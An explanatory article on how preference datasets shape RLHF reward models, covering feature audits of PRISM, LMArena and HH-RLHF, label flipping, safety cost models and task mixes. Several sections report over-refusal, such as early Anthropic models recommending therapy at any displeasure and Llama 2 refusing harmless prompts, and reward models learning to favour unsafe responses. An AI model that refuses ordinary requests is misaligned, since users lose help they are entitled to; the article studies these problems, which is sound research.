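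The likely reason is how the responses were generated. PRISM's came from 21 language models, sampled with high randomness, that varied in style and in how readily they refused. Community Alignment used a single model and prompted it to write four responses with diverse values, which produced a wide range of content in a fairly consistent style.

These are differences in *measurable* preferences, so the lack of a sustainability feature in PRISM doesn't mean its annotators are indifferent to the subject. A developer can run the first two steps of the method on unlabelled responses to check which preferences a planned dataset can measure before paying annotators.

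In their expressed preferences, PRISM's annotators disliked responses that asserted definitive opinions (−8 points), but they more strongly disliked responses that declined to express any opinion on a controversial topic (−14). They seem to have wanted a substantive answer that covered several viewpoints. A developer who saw only the first result might train a model to avoid opinions, which these annotators liked even less.

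### When irrelevance looks like a value

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower than responses that don't. This may not reflect hostility to environmentalism, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

A better explanation is that annotators were probably rejecting responses that didn't help the user. When one user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, the preferred response suggests a classic black tuxedo, and the rejected one recommends renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Another user wants help building a first website and gets advice about web hosts that run on renewable energy. The team had asked the model for diverse values, so it sometimes wrote a response around a value that had little to do with the request.

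The labels don't include this reason, so a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability in general, even when someone asks how to make a house more energy efficient. Movva and colleagues raise this kind of generalisation as a risk, but they didn't test whether a reward model trained on Community Alignment does this.

Irrelevance probably isn't the full explanation either. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, so the researchers could estimate how much an effect varies between them. For sustainability, the average coefficient was −0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as their model assumes, about one annotator in ten leans towards sustainability. The effect also varied significantly with annotators' politics and country, which would be surprising if everyone were reacting only to relevance.

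HH-RLHF has a similar problem with uncertainty. Responses that express uncertainty or deflect the question lose 14 points, and those that give direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question gain 7. The annotators may have wanted the assistant to answer when it could, but a model can also fit their labels by never expressing uncertainty. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research that found training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence.

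### Flipping the labels on LMArena

Because the method links each feature to particular pairs, a developer can change only those pairs. Movva and colleagues tested this on LMArena's preference against refusals. They found the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and swapped the preferred and rejected responses, so that the refusals became the preferred responses. Then they trained a three-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the best response the highest score.

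With the original labels, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions. Chance is 25%, so the model had learned to favour unsafe responses. After the researchers flipped the labels on 1,000 pairs, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

The change affected very few pairs. The researchers used two LMArena releases named for their 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, though fewer remained after filtering. A developer who could adjust only each source's share of the data would have had to give LMArena less weight overall, which would also have reduced the influence of its other comparisons. The improved model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

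The same 1,000 labels also affect LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks language models by Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses against other models. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the flipped labels, the ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

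Responses that avoided sexual role-play or description lost 14 points on LMArena, and the effect persisted after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. Flipping the refusal pairs would therefore leave some of the preference for sexual content.

### Who decides that a label is wrong?

Movva and colleagues call the LMArena labels "misaligned". The voters presumably disagreed, since they had asked for the content and picked the response that supplied it. Flipping the labels replaces the users' judgment about what they wanted with the researchers' judgment about what a model should do.

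Flipping labels based on the size of a feature treats clear cases and debatable ones the same way. Few people would object to flipping the label on one of the paper's examples, which involves a sexual story about a woman and her dog. Another example is a mock interview with a plane crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote it as dark comedy, and the other refused because it implied harmful acts. A reader of horror fiction could reasonably say that the voter was right to prefer the comedy and that the refusal was excessive.

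The benchmark doesn't settle the question, because its safety section also depends on someone's view of when a model should refuse. The rise from 8.9% to 46.2% shows that the edited data match that view more closely. The researchers would have needed a separate test to find out whether the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Annotators are not always consistent with themselves, which makes it harder to treat their labels as definitive. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that individual annotators gave on similar prompts. The median PRISM annotator's scores conflicted by 15 points or more on over half of these comparisons. In PluriHarms, another dataset of preference scores, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since similar prompts can call for different answers. But if the typical annotator is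 this variable, a developer can't fix the problem by removing a few careless annotators.

Other disagreements reflect stable differences in taste. The most divisive feature in Community Alignment was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Annotators preferred lists by a wide margin overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Training a model to learn one preference for everyone treats that minority's labels as noise, even though they aren't mistakes. Adjusting this feature alone for each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, improved prediction by at most 1.1%. The researchers suggest personalising only low-risk features such as formatting, since adapting a model to each user's politics could create an echo chamber.

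*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing each annotator's labels instead of just a combined one. HelpSteer2, for example, originally gave only the average score from five annotators, and its developers later released the individual scores. With individual labels, a developer can tell whether a proposed correction overrules a few annotators or nearly all of them. The paper also compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, in which a narrow or poorly documented choice of respondents can bias the result.

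### Two other ways to read a dataset

*Constitutional AI* uses written principles to produce preference labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with the labels and derives principles from them. A language model generates principles that might explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each one predicts the labels and retains the best. A language model then tries to reconstruct the labels from this short list.

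To check that the principles add information, the team reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons, so that a language model's default judgments would tend to disagree with them. Without principles, the model agreed with 34% of the reversed labels. With principles derived from half of the data, it agreed with 61% of the labels in the other half.

Their results support the contrast between PRISM and LMArena. The principle of choosing the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" predicted 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% on LMArena, where voters usually chose the other response. People in both datasets usually preferred numbered lists (72% in PRISM and 62% on LMArena).

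Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder with an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of the autoencoder's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 for the older method, which also missed LMArena's preference for unsafe responses. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to produce broad principles about clarity or directness, while the autoencoder finds narrower patterns such as the penalty for sustainability. But when the researchers put both sets of PKU-SafeRLHF features into one regression, eight of the older method's ten remained significant and only four of the autoencoder's did. They conclude that the methods could complement each other.

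In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of human values from a review of philosophy and ethics journals. They labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest of that dataset and two others. Information seeking and wisdom/knowledge were the two most common categories in two of the datasets, and information seeking came third in the other. Justice and rights was the least common category in all three, at 1.76% of HH-RLHF and less than 0.2% of the other two.

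Their figures reflect what the conversations are about more than what annotators prefer. Wisdom or knowledge accounts for 33.84% of the preferred texts in HH-RLHF and 33.71% of the rejected ones. For justice and rights, the two shares are identical. A question about buying a slave, for example, belongs in the justice category whichever response annotators prefer. The classifier may also have missed some real differences because it read at most 128 tokens of each text. In a long conversation, that limit may cut off the final responses, where the preferred and rejected texts differ.

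The audit is still useful for checking balance, because a dataset in which fewer than 2% of the examples concern justice or rights provides little evidence about how to handle those subjects. But the audit can't show whether a reward model will learn to favour justice, so a developer who added more conversations about them would still need to check which responses were preferred.

### What else could explain the conflicts?

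All the effects on win rates are correlations. A feature may predict the labels because annotators care about it, or because it tends to occur with something else they care about. Each regression controls for length but not for the other features, so the estimate for one feature can include part of the effect of a related one. On LMArena, cautious and noncommittal wording is associated with a win rate 21 points lower, and refusals with one 31 points lower. Many refusals are cautiously worded, so the two effects probably overlap. A reward model can learn either feature, whether or not it caused the annotators' choices.

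Comparisons between datasets are harder to interpret because the prompts, the annotators and the language models that wrote the responses all differ at once. The same person might reward compliance in one setting and caution in another.

The source of the responses can affect a reward model directly. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same for Community Alignment. They then compared the predictions for each pair between reward models that had trained on it and those that hadn't. In PRISM, one of the strongest influences on those predictions was which language model had written each response. The reward models learned to favour certain language models, and they did much worse on unseen pairs in which the annotator had rejected a response from a favoured model. The apparent preference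 for a neutral tone in PRISM could therefore be partly due to which models write that way.

Community Alignment avoids this problem by using a single writer, but Verhoeven and colleagues found a different problem. Their reward models performed particularly poorly on unseen pairs from annotators who had at most a secondary education. Almost all of these annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. The study held out each pair only five times and, like the others, shows associations rather than causes.

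The best available evidence on how the choice of annotator alone affects preferences comes from MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each group's choices agreed with traits such as verbosity, on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores for favouring longer responses were about 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. On every trait tested, any two groups' scores differed by at most 0.08, and the groups broadly favoured the same traits.

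This suggests that changing the annotators for the same prompts and responses can make a preference stronger or weaker without reversing it. But MultiPref's experts and non-experts may be more like each other than like LMArena's visitors or Reddit's users. None of these studies had LMArena visitors and HH-RLHF crowdworkers judge the same pairs, which would test this directly.

The answer matters to a developer who wants to combine the datasets, because a capable reward model can adapt to differences between prompts but not to differences between annotators that the prompts don't reveal.

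## What happens when comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness are mixed?

Anthropic collected the two parts of HH-RLHF separately, one from requests for help and the other from attempts to provoke harmful responses. This let Bai and colleagues vary the mix and measure how it affected their reward models.

### Training on one set and testing on the other

The balance between the sets changed over the project, as Anthropic used better models to write the responses:

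| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several responses (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models tuned with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Harmlessness pairs made up 49% of the first batch but 27% of the total. Nearly all of them came from the initial model, so the helpfulness and harmlessness sets differ in response quality as well as in their instructions.

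To isolate the effect of the mix, the researchers trained each reward model on 42,000 comparisons and varied the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would have scored about 50%, so these models had learned something that was wrong for the other set. One would expect this if helpfulness comparisons reward engaging with a request and harmlessness comparisons reward declining it.

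Training on mixed data largely solved the problem, especially for large models. Among models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the larger ones were more accurate on both sets and less sensitive to the proportions of the mix. In another test, the researchers kept all the data and multiplied the harmlessness loss. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

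The researchers suggest that a reward model may first work out which kind of request it has received and then score the response accordingly. The mix affects large models less, as in the joke example, perhaps because they are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones. The conflict seems fairly specific to helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers added comparisons between summaries, large reward models did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

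### Why the early models refused too much

A good reward model didn't guarantee a good policy. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's tuned models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting harmless requests is called over-refusal.

Bai and colleagues attribute the problem to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score well on harmful requests by recognising them and replying "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful requires a different skill for almost every request. During tuning, the policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within their range.

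The way Anthropic collected the harmlessness data made this worse. Crowdworkers continued each conversation from the more harmful response, so later turns contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to behave like a "hostage negotiator", who explains the problem and tries to change the person's mind, but their data mostly showed responses to avoid.

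The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The mix of prompts has to be balanced separately from the mix of comparisons, because a reward model that scores both kinds of request correctly can still produce an overcautious policy if too many of the prompts are harmful. They also recommended asking crowdworkers to choose the best response to a harmful request. In early trials, some crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful response, which led to errors in the data.

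### Llama 2's two reward models

In *Llama 2* (2023), a report on a family of open models, Meta instead used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It reasoned that a single model would have to both judge responses and distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones.

Each reward model still used a mix of data. For the helpfulness model, Meta combined all its helpfulness comparisons with equal parts of its safety data and public datasets. For the safety model, it used 90% safety data, including Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and 10% helpfulness data. That 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, which made up 47% of Meta's safety dataset. Both responses were unsafe in another 35%, and the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18%. Meta excluded any pair in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

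The company found these proportions by experiment. It kept the public data because it saw no harm from including it and thought the extra variety might make the reward models harder to exploit.

On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On the helpfulness comparisons, the safety model was right 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Many of the safety pairs were close calls, and the gap between the models was wider on the clearer ones. When annotators had called one response "significantly better", the safety model was wrong 5.7% of the time and the helpfulness model 10.1%. Unlike Anthropic's single-purpose models, neither fell below chance on the other's data, probably because each had trained on some of both kinds of comparison.

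Meta combined the two scores with a simple rule:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Meta's tests, 89% of the responses with a safety score below 0.15 were unsafe, but this threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. A higher threshold would catch more of them but would also apply the safety score to more harmless answers. After choosing which score to use, Meta rescaled it, partly to keep the reward in proportion to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

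### Separate rewards and costs

Llama 2's reward models learned from largely separate sets of comparisons, but *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments on the same responses. Crowdworkers labelled each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for each quality. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, so the crowdworkers don't have to decide which quality matters more.

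The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. If $y_h$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_h)-c(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_h\,c(x,y_h)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

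where $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. The safety labels thus supply the fixed zero that ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack, and a developer can set a limit that means the same thing for every prompt.

A developer could simply subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight $\nu$. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the two models give three possible responses these scores:

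| Response | Reward $r$ | Cost $c$ | $r-0.1c$ | $r-c$ | $r-5c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | −2 | 0.2 | 2 | **10** |
| Lists the combinations to avoid | 2 | −1 | 2.1 | **3** | 7 |
| Explains how to produce a toxic gas | 3 | +1 | **2.9** | 2 | −2 |

The dangerous response wins if the weight is below 0.5, the useful warning wins between 0.5 and 2, and the refusal wins above 2. If the developer instead picks the response with the highest reward among those with a cost of zero or less, the warning wins, because the refusal's lower cost no longer counts in its favor. But the developer still has to balance helpfulness against harmlessness when setting the limit. If the limit is −1.5, only the refusal qualifies.

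It is hard to enforce a limit on every response a model might write, so Dai and colleagues limit the average:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Training multiplies the cost by a weight $\lambda$, which rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Because the limit applies only to the average, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. In the example, a refusal with a cost of −2 and toxic-gas instructions with a cost of +1 average −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one later method, HC-RLHF, replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and another, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs.

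Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than the adaptive method in GPT-4 evaluations. In theory, the best policy under a limit on average harm is also best for some fixed weight, so the adaptive method probably does better because it finds a suitable weight and adjusts it as the policy changes.

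### Do separate labels help?

Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model trained on separate labels.

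The researchers applied the full method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. However, the researchers changed the mix of prompts in each round and added new attacks, so separate labels don't account for the whole improvement. They also don't report how often the model refused harmless requests in their main tests.

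*BeaverTails* (2023), which used a similar labelling scheme, found no significant correlation between a response's helpfulness reward and whether annotators had labelled it safe. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict on a particular request, but they needn't conflict across a whole dataset. The severe conflict in HH-RLHF may be partly due to how Anthropic collected the data.

A single preference can also leave out safety information that annotators have. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between medical answers and rated both on several safety criteria. Depending on the criterion, the answer they chose was rated no safer than the other in 39% to 46% of votes, so a developer can't infer safety ratings from preference labels. Because these figures include ties, they don't show that clinicians often preferred the more dangerous answer.

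### Several scores, or a criterion in the input

A developer can extend this approach to more than two qualities. Annotators rate each response for accuracy, safety, tone and so on, and a reward model learns to predict every rating. The developer then combines the scores, usually as a weighted sum $\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)$, and can change the weights without collecting new labels or training a new reward model. But the effect of a weight depends on the scale of its score. If safety scores range over ten points and tone scores over one, equal weights give safety far more influence. A sum also lets an excellent tone make up for unsafe advice, unless the developer limits that trade-off.

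Another option is to give the reward model the criterion along with the prompt and response, so that it computes $r(x,y,c)$, where $c$ can be a task label such as "safety" or a written principle such as "prefer the response that is honest about the story's weaknesses". This deals directly with hidden context, because the model's input identifies which instruction the annotators followed.

To train such a model, the developer needs to know which criterion applied to each comparison. It helps if annotators sometimes prefer a different response from the same pair when the criterion changes. If the label never changes with the criterion, the model can ignore the criterion. *Constitutional AI* also uses written principles, but applies them when it produces the labels, so changing a principle means producing new labels. A model that takes the principle as input when it scores a response can apply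 a new one immediately, though it may misinterpret unfamiliar wording.

Each design needs information that a single mixed dataset lacks, and each leaves the developer with a different balancing decision:

| Design | What it needs | Where the developer sets the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models with a switching rule | Separate comparisons for each quality, and tags for risky prompts | The data mix for each model, the tags and the threshold |
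| A reward model and a cost model | Both judgments on the same responses, plus safety labels | The cost limit and the definition of "unsafe" |
| Several attribute scores | Ratings for every attribute | The weights and the scales of the scores |
| A criterion in the input | A known criterion for each comparison | The wording of the criteria and the choice of which one applies |

### Measuring conflict within a dataset

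Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, object that separate models add complexity and computing costs, and try to reduce the conflict in the dataset itself. To measure it, they train a reward model on a whole dataset and record its accuracy $u_s$ on each of $n$ dimensions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They then make a copy for each dimension, train copy $i$ further on dimension $i$ alone, and record its new accuracy $\bar u_{i,s}$ on every dimension. The *alignment dimension conflict* (ADC) is the average squared drop on the other dimensions:

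$$\text{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s \ne i}\big(\min\{\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\,0\}\big)^2$$

Improvements count as zero, so they can't cancel out losses.

HH-RLHF, with two dimensions, scored 85.0, the square root of which gives a typical drop of about nine percentage points. UltraFeedback, with four dimensions, scored 67.2. The researchers built a dataset called Hummer from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 examined 400 pairs and suggested 37 dimensions, then reduced them to six chosen for low conflict: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. It scored every response on all six, and each pair was assigned to the dimension where the two responses' scores differed most.

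Hummer's conflict score was 14.4 with standard training. The score fell to 11.0 when the researchers also sampled more pairs from dimensions on which the model lagged, and removing pairs with small gaps brought it down to 9.6. The paper describes the conflict in existing datasets as 8 to 10 times as high, but its figures give a ratio of roughly 5 to 9.

They also measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to bypass safety training. All the models started at about 46%. Further training on harmlessness cut the rate for the HH-RLHF model by 22.5 points, while training on helpfulness raised it by 6.2. For the UltraFeedback model, training on instruction following raised it by 8.5 points. For the main Hummer model, training on a single dimension never raised the rate by more than 3.6 points, and training on empathy lowered it by 11.7.

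However, none of Hummer's six dimensions is harmlessness. The dataset shows that a developer can choose qualities that conflict less, but not that this resolves the conflict between helping people and refusing dangerous requests. A developer who needs the model to do both still has to include comparisons about both. The ADC could help compare versions of the same dataset, but comparing scores across datasets is harder because their dimensions differ.

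### Targets and spoilers

A reward model can also learn features that developers didn't intend to teach. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) calls these *spoilers* and the intended features *targets*. In HH-RLHF, the two targets are helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 17 spoilers include eloquence and positive sentiment.

GPT-4 Turbo marked which of the 19 features appeared in each text across 160,800 pairs. The researchers compared two open reward models with 435 million parameters each, one trained on the same data as the other plus HH-RLHF. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the reward when the prompt and the other features stayed the same. Harmlessness, a target feature, lowered the reward by 0.85 points in the model trained without HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 points in the model trained with it. Eloquence, a spoiler feature, raised the reward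 in both models, but the effect fell from 1.40 points to 0.81 with HH-RLHF.

The reward model's agreement with the human labels rose from 57% of pairs to 74%. It scored the rejected text higher on the remaining 26%, including 8% of pairs that the earlier model had ordered correctly.

Some of these errors may be due to poor labels. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't separate the two texts on helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. When it preferred one, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but only 34% of those that both got wrong. Either many of the labels in the second group were poor, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models assess helpfulness and harmlessness in similar ways that differ from the annotators'.

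The researchers also rewrote 1% of the pairs to change their style while keeping their meaning. Agreement fell by three points. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels hadn't changed, only a shift in how positive the text sounded significantly predicted new errors, and it raised the odds by just about 12% to 13%.

The useful distinction between targets and spoilers doesn't always hold across prompts. Refusal counts as a spoiler in this scheme, but the paper also lists the ability to refuse as a desirable trait. Refusing is desirable when someone wants help robbing a bank, but not when they want to know how banks prevent robberies. A single coefficient averages both cases, so it can't show whether a reward model has learned the difference.

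### Does more safety data still cause over-refusal?

Meta tested different mixes for *Llama 2* by keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples and adding between 0% and 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety share grew, average safety scores rose sharply and average helpfulness scores stayed about the same, but the models refused more harmless requests. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. False refusals were much more common on a set of 210 prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. An average helpfulness score can easily hide this problem, because few ordinary prompts sound dangerous.

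Recent work therefore adds harmless prompts of this kind to the training data. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 examples aimed at over-refusal. The researchers chose 1,200 of each type of example after measuring unsafe responses and false refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but for reinforcement learning. A tenth of its harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that sound risky but aren't.

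*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found a different ratio. It used 250 harmless prompts that looked toxic and varied the number of toxic ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with two or three toxic prompts for each harmless one. According to the paper, fewer toxic prompts gave the model too little variety to separate the two kinds, and at five to one, the toxic prompts dominated the loss. The method trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently and doesn't compare responses, so the ratio may not apply to preference pairs.

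The choice of harmless examples matters as well as their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) builds them from harmless phrases that resemble the ones that set off refusals. In one test, training on these examples cut the attack success rate from 84.55% to 9.70% and led to less over-refusal than training on other data. Harmless examples that were less similar to the harmful training data reduced successful attacks further but noticeably increased refusals. The researchers regard some tension between resisting attacks and avoiding over-refusal as inherent.

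Experiments with preference pairs have produced similar results but rarely measure over-refusal. Corrado and colleagues found that a model tuned only on safety comparisons got a perfect score on a toxicity benchmark but became less helpful. When they pooled those comparisons with UltraFeedback, results on a helpfulness benchmark fell significantly. Giving the two datasets equal weight worked about as well as their adaptive method.

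Model size may still matter. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) increased the share of pairs that reward protecting private information. As that share grew, accuracy on harmlessness comparisons fell steadily in a model with 270 million parameters but not in one with two billion. This resembles Anthropic's 2022 result, although the 2026 paper's two models differed in more than size.

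The trade-off is clearest within a single model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) made models refuse more often by adjusting their internal activations, without changing the training data. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at moderate strengths and closed as the adjustment grew, so stronger adjustments eventually made the model more cautious without making it more selective.

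*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones ($r = -0.032$). Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.30% of the harmful ones. Airavata, another open model, was worse on both counts, at 40.70% and 11.70%. One model can therefore be both safer and more helpful than another, even if added caution would still make either one somewhat less helpful.

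The trade-off persists in experiments from 2026, but these mostly use small open models, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. The trade-off is also hard to measure. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained a search agent with rewards for both safety and helpfulness. The agent refused fewer than 15% of OR-Bench prompts, but some of those refusals were debatable. When a user asked about recreating the look of a dangerous chemical reaction for a video, the agent declined to imitate the reaction but offered safe ways to get a similar effect, and the benchmark counted this as a refusal.

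## How does the mix of tasks change what a tuned model does well?

Researchers can test how the mix of tasks affects a model by training the same model on different datasets with the same settings and comparing the results. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, using five public datasets, eight models and 14 benchmarks.

### Five datasets, one set of training settings

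The largest dataset was the preference mix from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training (the stages after pretraining). The mix combines at least seven sources, including UltraFeedback and WildChat. The ORPO dataset, which shares its name with a training method, collects high-scoring pairs from several open datasets. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 are general collections aimed at helpfulness. Each pair in Code-Preference-Pairs contains a working program with explanatory comments and a copy with bugs inserted.

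The researchers ran DPO mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, after giving both the same SFT. The 14 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code.

| Preference data | Approximate pairs | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tulu 3 mix | 273,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
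| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.16 | 58.11 |

The Tulu 3 mix also came first among the five on the other six models, which have one to eight billion parameters. However, nearly all the models were trained on their data only once, so a bigger dataset also meant more training. With 128 pairs per update, Llama was updated about 2,130 times on the Tulu 3 mix and about 80 times on HelpSteer2.

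### When every pair is about code

Code-Preference-Pairs shows the effect of the task mix most clearly. It raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 57.93 to 70.68, more than any of the other four datasets did. But the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 54.95 to 45.05, and two common-sense benchmarks fell by six or seven points. These gains and losses nearly cancel out in the overall average, which rose by 0.07, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the training had done almost nothing.

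The damage varied between models. Qwen gained 12 points on HumanEval and lost nothing on ARC-Challenge. The code data raised HumanEval scores in all eight models and lowered ARC-Challenge scores in six. It also lowered all eight models' scores on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The code pairs don't cover pronouns or school science, but the parameters that training adjusts to favour working code also affect those tasks, and there are no other pairs to offset the effect.

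A mixed dataset can avoid much of this loss. About 12% of the Tulu 3 mix, or 34,000 pairs, is code. That was enough to give Llama roughly three quarters of the HumanEval gain from code-only training, while its ARC-Challenge score rose by three points.

### What the public datasets contain

To measure the task shares, Djuhera and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model assign each prompt to one of 12 categories:

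| Task category | Tulu 3 mix | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding and debugging | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Advice seeking | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Brainstorming | 2.1% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
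| Data analysis | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Planning | 1.9% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Editing | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Role playing | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Information seeking is the largest category in all four. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each account for 1% to 6%. Brainstorming and rewriting made up larger shares of the requests that OpenAI's customers submitted in 2022, at 11% and 7%, although the two sets of categories don't match exactly.

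These shares come from the paper's appendix and agree with its main text. Another table in the paper lists mathematics as 5.3% of the Tulu 3 mix and information seeking as 48.6%, but its figures for the filtered datasets can't be right. They show information seeking rising from 33.4% of 187,000 pairs to 38.7% of 190,000, which would take about 11,000 new pairs, but the researchers added only 3,000. The appendix figures imply an increase of about 2,700 information-seeking pairs.

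The prompts also differ in quality and language. The same Llama model rated more than three quarters of the prompts "good" or "excellent" in every dataset except HelpSteer2, where it rated 35% average or worse. About 12% of the Tulu 3 mix is not in English, compared with 1% to 4% of the others.

### Filtering for quality, then restoring tasks

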